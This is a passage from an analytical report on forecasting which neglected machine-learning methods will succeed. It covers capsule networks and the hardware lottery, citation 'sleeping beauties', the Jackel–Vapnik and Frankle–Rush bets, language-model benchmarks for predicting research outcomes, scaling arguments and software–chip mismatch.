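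Even a good design had little time to earn back its cost. If ordinary processors double in speed every 1.6 years, a chip that starts ten times faster keeps its lead for 1.6 × log₂(10), or 5.3 years. Developing the chip takes two to three of those years, which leaves about two to three years to sell it. Hooker cites a rule of thumb that a chip pays for itself only if it is used for more than three years.

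Demand for neural chips came when large internet companies began running neural networks for millions of people, and Google put its own chips into service in 2015. The chips of the 1990s failed as products, but the idea behind them succeeded after a long delay. The base rate of revival for neglected methods therefore depends partly on whether one counts products or ideas.

Hierarchical temporal memory came from Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company Numenta in 2005 to develop a theory of the brain's cortex. The method stores each input as a small set of active cells and strengthens links between cells that become active one after another, so it learns to predict what comes next. In 2015 it had the best score on a benchmark that Numenta had created for detecting anomalies in streams of measurements, such as the load on a server. Other researchers later argued that many of the benchmark's examples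 were trivial or wrongly labelled. The method ran on ordinary computers and such data were plentiful, so it is hard to name a resource it lacked. Numenta has since moved on to other work. Of the five methods, this is the clearest failure and the one whose early evidence depended most on its inventors.

### Capsule networks and their early promise

Pooling discards some information about where things are, and Hinton considered this a mistake. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) replaced single units with capsules, which are groups of units that together output a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that some object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and slant.

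Each capsule predicts the output of every capsule in the layer above. If a capsule for a nose and a capsule for a mouth predict the same face in the same position, the face is probably there. A procedure called routing then increases the share of each capsule's output that goes to the higher capsules it agrees with:

c_ij = exp(b_ij) / Σ_k exp(b_ik)

b_ij ← b_ij + (prediction of i for j) · (output of j)

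Here c_ij is the share that capsule i sends to capsule j. All the b values start at zero, so with two higher capsules each gets half. If the agreement is 0.8 with one and 0.1 with the other, the shares become 67% and 33%. If the agreement stays the same in the next round, they become 80% and 20%.

| Test | Convolutional network, errors | Capsule network, errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 0.39% | 0.25% |
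| Two digits on top of each other | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| Digits distorted in ways not seen in training | 34% | 21% |

The capsule network tested on ordinary digits had 8.2 million weights, compared with 35.4 million for the convolutional network. In 2018 Hinton, Sabour and Frosst reported that another version of the capsule network made 45% fewer errors than the best earlier system on a set of NORB toy images. Capsules now beat convolutional networks on digits and toys, the same two kinds of test on which convolutional networks had earlier looked promising.

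A careful reader could have noticed that the digit results gave little support for routing, the main new idea. When Sabour and colleagues also trained their network to redraw each digit from its capsule, using three rounds of routing instead of one reduced the error from 0.29% to 0.25%. Without the redrawing task, the error was 0.34% with one round and 0.35% with three. The extra rounds therefore made a difference of at most four images in 10,000, and the case for routing rested mostly on the overlapping digits.

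Capsules then failed to work well on large collections of photographs. The best capsule result on ImageNet cited in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) is 60% correct on the first guess, from 2019. AlexNet had scored roughly the same seven years earlier, and the best other systems had reached about 90%.

### Did the method fail, or the tools?

In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) blame software tools for much of the difficulty of trying unusual ideas. Developers optimize a few standard operations, such as multiplying two large matrices, and anything else runs slowly. Capsule layers need many small matrix multiplications, which Barham and Isard found ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but poorly on graphics processors and other accelerators. The fastest practical solution was to build capsules out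 of standard operations, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. Automatic tools for writing new operations sometimes did well, but in one trial with an ordinary convolution, the result was still eight times too slow after an hour's search.

Programmers could remove part of this handicap. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks*, rearranged the data so that a graphics processor could do the small multiplications together. This cut the time for one training step on a five-layer network from 2,220 milliseconds to 510. They suspect that the slowness of capsule layers is why nobody had built networks with fifty or a hundred of them. *FastCaps* (2025) describes removing unneeded connections and simplifying the routing so that capsules run efficiently on reprogrammable chips.

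Some of the computation comes from the method itself, however. According to Mitterreiter and colleagues, the computation for routing between two layers of n capsules with d numbers each grows as n²d², while that for attention grows as n²d + nd². With 1,000 capsules of 16 numbers, routing takes about 16 times as much arithmetic as attention, and a better chip would speed up both.

The best evidence against the method is in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (Paik, Kwak and Kim, 2019), which compared five versions of routing with the same networks using fixed equal shares. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the original version scored 88.4% after three rounds of routing and 90.9% with equal shares. Three other versions also did worse than equal shares, though two of them by only about a quarter of a point. The fifth did better, but by less than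 the usual variation between runs. Routing did not help with rotated or shifted digits either, although that was its purpose.

Slow tools cannot explain this result, because both networks used the same capsules and finished training. But Paik and colleagues put the capsules on top of a 34-layer convolutional network, which may have left little for routing to add.

Mitterreiter and colleagues tested 121 network designs with more capsule layers. In one with 16 capsules per layer, 63% of those in the fourth layer had died, meaning their output was close to zero for every image. Training changes a capsule's weights in proportion to its output, and the correction that reaches the capsule is proportional to those weights. Once the output and weights are both near zero, neither can recover. Equal shares kept all the capsules in use and gave better accuracy. Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that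 the original design most likely cannot be scaled up.

Deep convolutional networks once had vanishing derivatives too, until better response curves and starting weights largely solved the problem. Defenders of capsules could fairly point to this, but the early convolutional networks at least beat their rivals on the tasks they could learn. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, dispute even the claim that capsules cope better with distorted images.

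An experiment could separate the two explanations:

1. Write efficient programs for the capsule operations, as Chen and colleagues did.
2. Train capsule networks of several sizes on the 1.2 million ImageNet contest images, once with routing and once with equal shares.
3. Train convolutional networks with the same number of arithmetic operations, and spend the same effort on tuning each kind.
4. Plot the errors against the number of operations and, separately, against the training time.

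If capsule networks with routing do better than their competitors for the same number of operations but worse for the same training time, the problem is the tools. If they do worse on both measures, and the gap does not close as the networks grow, the problem is the method. If splitting each capsule's output equally works as well as routing it, then routing, the central idea, adds nothing on any hardware.

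Hooker rightly says that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, but this experiment can now be run on existing hardware. A modern data-centre chip can sustain about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, enough to finish AlexNet's whole calculation in under an hour and a half. Even if capsules ran a hundred times slower, the run would take six days. Nobody seems to have published the full comparison. Until someone does, the evidence suggests that capsules have been held back more by the method itself than by the tools.

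Capsules still have users. *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) uses them to recognise fruit in collections of 2,633 to 55,244 images, and *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) prefers them because they "work especially well on small datasets". A small niche is compatible with either explanation.

### Papers that science recognised late

Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts little notice for years and then suddenly a great deal. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a score for this that needs no arbitrary cut-off. They draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its year of publication to those in its peak year. For every year up to the peak, they measure how far the actual count falls below the line and divide by the actual count, or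 by 1 if the count is zero. The sum is the score B:

ℓ_t = c_0 + (c_m − c_0) t / t_m

B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), summed from t = 0 to t_m

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t, and c_m is the number in the peak year t_m. An invented paper shows the calculation:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Line | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
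| Contribution to B | 0 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

B is 18. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would have a B of zero. Ke and colleagues date the awakening to the year when the citation curve is farthest from the line, which is year 4 here.

They calculated B for 22 million papers and found that the scores form a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. The top 1% starts at a score of about 33, and the highest score is 11,600, for a 1906 paper on adsorption that woke in 2002. The second-highest belongs to a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide, which woke in 2007, three years after physicists isolated graphene and gave people a new reason to make the material. A paper often wakes because a different field finds a use for it. Among the thousand papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other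 disciplines.

Ke and colleagues conclude that late recognition is not exceptional, while *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls it "more or less rare". Both can be right, since the delay in recognition can vary continuously across papers and still be extreme for very few. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) repeats a finding from his earlier work that is more useful to a forecaster. Among papers that hardly anyone cites, the chance of later recognition falls steeply the longer the neglect lasts. Long neglect is therefore a bad sign on average, despite the famous exceptions.

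These studies do not give a base rate for methods. Ke and colleagues left out papers that nobody had cited, which removed 12.8 million of the 35.2 million in their main database, including any good ideas that were never recognized. Citation counts also miss practical use, since a bank that read checks with LeCun's network had no reason to cite him. The 2018 study *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* looked at delays in both patents and papers and found almost no correlation between the two (0.09).

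LeCun's own papers fit the pattern only in part. The data of Ke and colleagues end in 2011, before citations to these papers surged, and cover journals, although much of computer science appears at conferences. An exact score would need yearly citation counts up to the peak. The 1998 paper was never really neglected, because people who used the MNIST digits cited it throughout, but it would probably still score high, since a huge later boom can make even a well-known paper look neglected. As an invented example, suppose it had 100 citations every year until 2012, which is far more than most papers ever get, and then rose steadily to 5,000 in 2020. Its B would be about 240, well inside the top 1%.

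Citations also don't show what people valued in a paper. Sabour and colleagues, Paik and colleagues, and Mitterreiter and colleagues all cite the 1998 paper for its dataset of handwritten digits, while working on a rival to its network. The 1989 paper on postal codes is probably a better example of a sleeper, because it had no popular dataset to keep people citing it.

### From a signal to a probability

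Suppose that 2% of neglected methods eventually succeed, and that some early signal appears in 70% of the successes and 10% of the failures. All three numbers are illustrative. Of 1,000 neglected methods, 20 succeed and 14 of them show the signal. The other 980 fail, and 98 of them show it too. A method with the signal therefore has a chance of 14 in 112, or 12.5%. In general, with base rate r, the chance is:

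0.7r / (0.7r + 0.1(1 − r))

The signal is a good one, seven times as common among successes as among failures, yet seven out of eight methods that show it are false alarms. The result depends heavily on the base rate, and also on how often failures show the signal:

| Base rate | Chance if 10% of failures show the signal | Chance if 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| 2% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 27% | 11% |
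| 10% | 44% | 21% |
| 20% | 64% | 37% |

If the NORB results were a signal of this strength, and 10% of failed methods also showed it, then the estimate that convolutional networks had a one in four chance assumed a base rate of about 4.5%. Someone who thought 2% was more realistic should have estimated a one in eight chance, which might still have justified a year of a student's time.

Further signals help only if they are independent. With a 2% base rate, a second independent signal of this strength would raise the chance from 12.5% to 50%, while one that merely repeats the first would leave it at 12.5%. The digit records and the check reader came largely from the same laboratory and depended on the same skill, so they were closer to one signal than two. The traffic-sign contest added more because two laboratories did well on a new task against open competition, a kind of result capsule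 networks never had.

Nobody knows what fraction of neglected methods eventually succeed. Two of the five methods in the comparison group did, if LSTMs and linear recurrent models count as the successes. The five are not a random sample, and even if they were, the result would be compatible with any base rate from about 5% to 85%. If the true rate were 2%, a researcher would need a random sample of about 500 neglected methods to expect ten successes, and finding ten would still leave a plausible range from about 1% to nearly 4%. The sample would have to come from old records, such as every method presented at a conference in a given year, because lists compiled from memory leave out forgotten failures.

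## Bets and experiments on predicting which ideas succeed

Without a base rate, a forecaster has to rely on expert judgement. Researchers often give opinions about rival methods, but few state them precisely enough before the outcome for anyone to check them later. Two people at Bell Labs did so in 1995, a year before the first banks started using LeCun's check reader.

### The wager between Jackel and Vapnik

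Larry Jackel headed the laboratory's research group on adaptive systems, and Vladimir Vapnik was the leading proponent of the support vector machine. Jackel bet that by 2000 a theory with definite conditions and bounds would explain why large networks trained by backpropagation work well on large datasets. Vapnik bet against this, adding that he would still win if he found the theory himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Hinton later showed the written bet to his students in a lecture.

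Hinton says both men were wrong. Researchers did not have the theory by 2000, and people were still asking for it much later. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) describes a conference panel whose moderator challenged deep learning researchers to explain the mathematics behind their methods. Vapnik lost the other bet because Simard's group at Microsoft and LeCun's in New York were training convolutional networks by backpropagation in 2003 and 2004.

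Vapnik worded his bet as "nobody", so a single user was enough for him to lose. Hinton says that by the late 1990s most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation. If Vapnik had bet instead that most of his colleagues would abandon it by 2005, he would probably have won, and people might now cite the bet as proof of his foresight.

Jackel and Vapnik apparently both thought the lack of a theory was the decisive obstacle for neural networks. Jackel expected someone to develop one within five years, and Vapnik expected networks to die out because they lacked one. Vapnik's view was reasonable, since support vector machines had a better theory and gave repeatable results. LeCun's reply to Ali Rahimi, which also circulates as *Yann Response*, argues against this view by listing inventions that preceded the science behind them, such as the telescope, the steam engine and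 the airplane. The list shows that a method can succeed without a theory, but it omits inventions that had no theory and never worked.

Hinton thinks the main obstacles were practical. He says computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small. The dataset figure is about right for photographs, since AlexNet's training set was about 130 times the size of Caltech 101. Hinton also blames starting weights that were too small, which was a fault in the method itself but easy to fix.

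Jackel and Vapnik knew these networks as well as almost anyone, and both had helped to invent the 1993 learning-curve method. They knew how a network responds to training on more digits, but this gave them little advantage over anyone else in predicting how many photographs people would put on the web or how fast video game chips would be in 2010.

### Will transformers still lead in January 2027?

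In a more recent bet, Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard and later chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, wagered that the transformer would remain dominant. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, took the other side. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold about the bet, Frankle wins if, on January 1, 2027, "a Transformer-like model" still holds "the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing".

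Rush explained his side in *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022). S4, one of Albert Gu's state-space models, had impressed him, and he wanted to believe that somebody in a lab with a small budget could come up with something radically new. While preparing a recent talk on how transformers had changed in five years, he had also found no important changes to the core design. Even so, he already expected to lose. He said that companies avoid risky changes because they have to plan very large models years ahead, and that because the transformer works now, people will build hardware to suit it, which makes every alternative harder to try. He described the bet as being about "the sociology of science" as much as language processing.

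According to TubeGraph's machine-generated summary of an interview with Frankle, he considers it "ahistorical" to expect a replacement for the transformer at any moment, because the field took roughly a generation to get from the LSTM to the transformer. But he grants that LSTMs might have done as well if people had put the same effort into scaling them up. So neither man would treat a win for Frankle as proof that the transformer is the better design.

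Forecasters mostly favour Frankle. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) covers the same proposition, and 19 forecasters gave it 98% in late 2025. The Manifold market stood at only 64% in April 2026. A related market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, had reached 97% by December 2025. Its rules counted a new design as a change only if it differed from the transformer as much as the transformer differs from recurrent networks.

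The wager has no such rule, and Frankle could still lose because of its wording. One trader on Manifold asked Rush about mixtures of experts, which send each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. According to the trader, Rush said they count as transformers if the experts are transformers. That removed a large uncertainty, because over 60% of the frontier models released in 2025 were mixtures of experts, according to the blog post *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. Models such as Qwen3.5, which mix linear recurrence with attention, are harder to classify, and neither man seems to have published a ruling on them.

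No leading language model is known to work without attention, and little time remains for one to appear. A fair estimate of Frankle's chance of winning is about 95%, and most of the remaining doubt is about definitions. Rush may therefore lose even though the kind of model he backed is now used commercially. The abstract of his later MLSys talk, *Do we need Attention?*, calls the bet an "off-hand wager".

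Two bets are far too few to measure anyone's skill, and more are hard to find. Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker report in *Betting on Bets* that AI researchers universally approve of scientific betting but almost never offer a bet. In their magazine column, they published ten predictions by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft for others to bet against, but nobody did.

### Choosing the better of two research ideas

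Researchers can work around the shortage of volunteers by using questions that published papers have already answered. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The task was to pick the idea that had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They used 6,000 pairs to train a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 1,585 newer pairs to test it.

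The main risk in such a test is that the model's training data already contains the answer. Wen and colleagues made sure that at least one idea in every test pair had appeared after June 1, 2024, when the model's training data ended. The system could search only for related papers published before that date. The idea descriptions left out all results, and sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers.

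They also asked the system each question twice, with the ideas in opposite order, and marked the question wrong if the system changed its answer. Under this rule, a system that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average, while one that picks an idea arbitrarily but chooses it both times scores 50%. GPT-4.1 scored about 51% before the extra training and 77% after it.

To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 49%, and the system was right on 29, or 64%. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the human score to 60%, but that figure is inflated because the experts are chosen after seeing their results. A lead of seven pairs out of 45 is too small to show how far ahead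 the system is.

The experts' failure to beat a coin is the more interesting result. On average, 75% of individual answers agreed with the majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time:

(2 × 5 + 10 × 4 + 20 × 3) ÷ (32 × 5) = 69%

(Of the 32 ways five coins can fall, 2 are unanimous, 10 split four to one and 20 split three to two.) So these experts hardly had a common view to judge as right or wrong. They worked quickly from summaries, on pairs that Wen and colleagues describe as challenging, and might do better with more time and access to the literature.

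| Test | Pairs | Trained or best system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, all test pairs | 1,585 | 77% | 51%, same model without extra training |
| The same, pairs given to experts | 45 | 64% | 49%, experts' majority |
| The same, unpublished ideas | 33 | 64% | – |
| Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, language tasks | 869 | 77% | 61%, GPT-5 |
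| The same, other fields | 705 | 46% | 46%, GPT-5 |
| *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) | 18,438 | 61.5% | 50.8%, always choosing the more complex solution |

The unpublished ideas provide the best protection against leaked answers. They came from an earlier study in which researchers spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea, and none had appeared on the internet. The system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Each pair compared a new idea with an established baseline, so always choosing the baseline would also have scored well if most of the new ideas failed.

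A system could also score well just by picking the newer idea, because papers usually report that the new method beats the old one. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whichever idea was newer, and that adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea did not mislead the system's predictions. But the system was right 81% of the time when the winning idea was the more specialised one, and only 62% of the time on the remaining pairs. If Sutton is right that general methods win in the long run, this is a serious weakness in a long-range forecaster.

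Mule and colleagues used public leaderboards instead of single papers, and trained a model small enough for most laboratories to run. It matched the 77% scored by Wen's system and easily beat GPT-5. Their main precaution was to keep any idea from appearing in both the training and test sets. But the two sets covered the same years, so the underlying model's original training data might have included reports of some test results. In one version of the system, the written explanations shrank to brief remarks, such as that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates.

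The small model's accuracy dropped to 46% on tasks outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. This was partly because the second set of questions was harder, as it included pairs with nearly equal results, which the first set left out. Another version of the model scored 67% on Wen's test pairs. What the models learn evidently carries over to similar research, but less so to more distant fields.

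### Predicting how much an idea will help

Knowing which of two ideas is better is of limited use if both are worthless. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, therefore asked five current models to predict a program's score after a proposed change. AI systems wrote 288 changes to programs for eight old machine learning competitions, half meant to help and half meant to harm, and then ran them. The experiments were new, so their results could not have been in the models' training data, though the competitions were public. Bansal and colleagues dropped 19 changes that failed to run or got no usable prediction.

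The best forecaster, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and the worst did so for 69%. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.49, so they explained about half of the variation in the results. Under a simple statistical model, someone who always runs the forecaster's top-ranked idea gets √R² of the possible gain, or 70% here.

Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When a change actually improved the score by two units (standard deviations for that task), Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average, and the slope over all the changes was 0.61. Any imperfect forecaster will show this pattern, because it cannot tell an outstanding idea from a good one and has to hedge. Looking from the prediction to the result gives a different slope:

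R² ÷ 0.61 = 0.49 ÷ 0.61 = 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one unit, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were slightly exaggerated. For the other four models, the average was between 0.6 and 0.75. A forecaster can thus exaggerate on average and still underestimate how much the few best ideas help, and those are the ideas that people searching neglected methods hope to find.

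In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran a similar test on 1,173 experiments from tasks they had written and kept secret. The models could see the scores of earlier experiments in the same series. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, relative to the usual change from one experiment to the next. Random variation between runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

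Models do better still when they can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and 24 human experts the same problems, the same programming assistant and 40 hours on one graphics processor. Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best expert on each task to reach the same score, though the uncertainty ranges from almost no advantage to more than a fourfold one. When the experimenters hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient in their use of computing time, but with so few tasks, that drop could be due to chance.

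Prediction is harder in the natural sciences for both models and specialists. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that leading models correctly predicted 14–26% of experimental outcomes and that specialists, three quarters of them with doctorates, correctly predicted about 20%. The specialists' confidence was a good indicator of whether they were right.

### Early-warning systems for influential papers

Some systems try to predict a paper's influence instead of its experimental results. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes Scientific Judge, a language model trained on citation records to recognise work with more long-term impact. Its developers tested it on papers from later years and from fields it had not seen. They also compared papers with similar authors, institutions, dates and topics, because a system could otherwise do well by favouring famous people and fashionable subjects.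 The gains persisted in these comparisons.

A simpler approach is to score a paper by how often people cite the papers most similar to it. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) uses such a score to argue that ideas written by AI systems lie in less influential areas than human papers that follow up the same work. The score's rank correlation with a paper's own citations is 0.155. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, picking the higher-scoring of two papers would identify the more cited one about 55% of the time. The score may be adequate for comparing averages over thousands of papers, but it would be nearly useless for choosing a single paper.

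These systems learn from what researchers already value, and a neglected method is by definition one that few researchers value. In 2000, a paper on convolutional networks for photographs would have had a low neighbour score, because the papers most similar to it were also rarely cited. A model trained on that year's NIPS decisions would have learned to give lower scores to papers that used the phrase "neural networks". The benchmark *IdeaTaste* (2026) explicitly uses the community's choices as its standard, scoring a model by how closely its proposals match what a field goes on to pursue. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model's judgement resembles that of researchers, but it would have penalised a model that proposed large convolutional networks for photographs in 2003.

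### Why neglected methods are harder to forecast

All these prediction experiments concern results that somebody could obtain in days or months with existing equipment. Convolutional networks took more than twenty years to work well on photographs, and the method that performed better changed in that time. Suppose someone in 2008 had asked whether a convolutional network trained in the ordinary way or a good system of hand-designed features would score better on Caltech 101 with 30 images per category. A perfect forecaster would have chosen the hand-designed features, but that answer would have been a poor guide to which method would do better in 2012.

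For a method with a missing input, a forecaster needs two estimates:

chance of success = chance that the input arrives in time × chance that the method then wins

The experiments bear only on the second factor, whether a method wins once it has the inputs it needs, and only for methods that already have them. If a forecaster gave a method a 77% chance of winning once it had enough data, and a 30% chance of getting that data within ten years, its chance of succeeding within ten years would be about 23%. An expert on the method may have no special insight into whether the data will arrive in time, and Jackel and Vapnik had none.

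Accuracy on pairs also overstates how useful a system would be in a search. One idea in each pair has to win, whereas most neglected methods may fail. If 2% of methods went on to succeed, a system that flagged 77% of future successes and 23% of future failures would be right about one in sixteen of the methods it flagged.

Predictions also depend on records of similar work. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) examines how far records of past experiments improve a model's predictions, including on targets that have no records of their own. Neglected methods often lack such records because few people have run the experiments. Wen and colleagues found that the same extra training raised the score of an older model, whose knowledge ended in September 2021, only from 45% to 54%. They suspect that its outdated knowledge partly explains the result, though the model was also weaker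 in general. If three years make that much difference, forecasting over twenty years would be much harder.

The tests also contain few new methods to judge. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final solutions by originality, along with about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. It found that all their components already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' solutions, of which 72% combined known parts, 20% adjusted a known recipe and 8% altered a part. Adapting existing methods is sensible for both people and models when they have 40 hours of computing to raise a score.

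A direct test on convolutional networks would need a forecaster who does not know that they succeeded. Every current language model has been trained on text about AlexNet, and every expert knows about it. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 2004 and have it rank all the methods then being tried on photographs, including those now forgotten, by how likely they seemed to succeed.

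## Testing methods that are neglected now

Such a ranking would still rely on already published work. For a method neglected today, people can also run the experiment that nobody ran for convolutional networks in the early 2000s. It is hard to choose an experiment that is small enough to be practical and still informative if the method loses.

### A procedure in six steps

1. Name the missing input and say roughly how much of it would be enough.
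2. Estimate when that amount will be affordable.
3. Compare how fast the errors of the method and its best rival fall as both grow, instead of comparing them at one size.
4. Correct for poor software and unsuitable chips.
5. Write down in advance what result would end the bet.
6. Set a date to test again.

For computation, the second step is simple arithmetic. If the price halves every h years:

waiting time = h × log₂(cost today ÷ budget)

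A test that costs $50 million today will fit a budget of $500,000 after its price halves 6.6 times, which takes about 13 years if the price of computing halves every two years. The price of labelled data does not fall so predictably. Labelling Li's photographs became affordable almost overnight when she found Mechanical Turk. If the method still needs a new idea, nobody can estimate when it will be ready to test.

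The fifth step stops people from blaming each new failure on yet another missing input. The condition has to specify which tests count and who judges them, or people will end up arguing about definitions, as could happen with the Frankle–Rush wager. A sensible date for the sixth step is when the price of the missing input has fallen to about a tenth of what it was, since an earlier test would mostly repeat the last one. If the price halves every two years, that takes six to seven years.

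For convolutional networks in 2004, the missing input was labelled photographs, perhaps 5,000 per category. A test with ten categories would have taken 50,000 photographs, which Li's students could have sorted in about three weeks at the rate she later worked out for them. A collection of this size, CIFAR-10, appeared in 2009, and the first results on it were lukewarm. A network of Krizhevsky's scored about 79% in 2010, and the next year a much simpler system, which fed features found by clustering to a support vector machine, scored about 80%. Larger convolutional networks reached about 89% in 2012. Someone who had run the small test once, with one modest network, would have reported a tie and perhaps given up, so the third step matters more than it may seem.

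### Advantages that grow with scale

Suppose that a new method's error falls as A·C^(−a) when its training compute C grows, and an old method's error falls as B·C^(−b). (Both errors are measured above the floor that no method can beat.) To match the new method, the old one needs more compute by this factor:

advantage = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b − 1)

If a and b are equal, the advantage is the same at every size, and one small test is enough to find it. If a is 0.06 and b is 0.05, the advantage grows as C^0.2, so it increases tenfold when compute increases 100,000-fold. A method that needs twice as much compute as its rival in a small test would need only a fifth as much in a test 100,000 times larger.

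The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the target became harder. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, all with fewer than 30 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the curves continue, the factor was about 77 at the amounts of compute people used in 2017.

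Most other improvements were different. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main changes made to the transformer after 2017, such as better ways of encoding word positions, and the slope of the curve hardly changed. Most of these changes saved less than a factor of two each. Their gains also overlapped, since multiplying them together gives a total advantage over the LSTM of 21.7 times, but the measured advantage was 7.9 times.

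The earlier study *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a factor of 3,360. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between network size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Smaller reports support the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the most effective innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model trained with relatively few chips, work best at scale.

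The factor of 352 is a fragile extrapolation, far beyond anything Gundlach and colleagues trained. If the estimate of a/b is off by 0.1, the predicted advantage after a 100,000-fold increase in compute is off by a factor of three. Their LSTMs also had only one layer, though they checked that two layers did worse. And they cite several studies that found almost no difference in slope between architectures. A forecaster should therefore assume that a neglected method's curve runs parallel to its rival's until tests at several sizes show otherwise, since it is easy to claim that a method will win at scale even when it loses every small test.

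### Software and chips in the way

*The Grand Illusion* (2023) measured how well machine learning software runs on different chips. Mince, Dinh and colleagues sampled more than 60 functions from each of three popular libraries and ran the libraries' own tests of those functions on an Nvidia graphics processor and on a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks.

| Library | Functions that passed every test, graphics processor | Functions that passed every test, TPU |
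|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 92% | 57% |
| TensorFlow | 78% | 71% |
| JAX | 98% | 97% |

Of the 43 PyTorch functions timed on both a GPU and a TPU, 35 ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. Convolution was among the least affected, taking 67 milliseconds instead of 46. Sorting a list took 948 milliseconds instead of 0.16, about six thousand times as long. Switching chips would therefore have made an idea that relied on sorting look hopeless, while hardly affecting one that relied on convolution. The chip itself was not the main problem, because over 90% of the functions in JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, ran faster on the TPU.

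These figures probably exaggerate the trouble for a whole program. The tests were small, so fixed delays make up much of the measured time, and the software and chips are now several years old. Hooker co-wrote the survey, and nobody seems to have repeated it with current versions. But Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was still working on TorchTPU, a project to make PyTorch run properly on its chips, so the gap evidently lasted.

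Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind complain on the blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, that researchers now recast every problem as a series of matrix multiplications because chips do those so well. They want chip designers to make today's accelerators more general. They offer no new measurements, but their complaint carries some weight because they work for a company that makes such chips.

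Any allowance for a neglected method's poor software needs a limit, because otherwise every bad result could be blamed on the software. Suppose a program for the method reaches 2% of a chip's rated speed, while a well-tuned transformer reaches 40%. Better software could make the method about 20 times faster by matching the transformer's 40%, and at most 50 times faster by reaching the full rated speed. If the method takes 200 times as long as the transformer to reach the same accuracy, better software alone would not close the gap on that chip.

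### Joint-embedding predictive world models

LeCun has argued since 2022 that machines should learn by predicting what happens next in the world, but not by predicting every pixel, since most details (the movement of leaves, for example) are unpredictable and irrelevant. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder f turns each video frame into a list of numbers, and a predictor p works out the list for a later frame:

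loss = ‖p(f(x), a) − f(y)‖²

Here x is the present frame, y is the later one and a is the action taken between them. A robot can plan with such a model by trying many sequences of actions in the predictor and choosing the one that ends closest to the encoding of a picture of the goal. The known danger is collapse, where the encoder gives the same numbers for every frame. The loss is then zero but the model is useless, so designers have to add something that keeps the encodings of different frames distinct.

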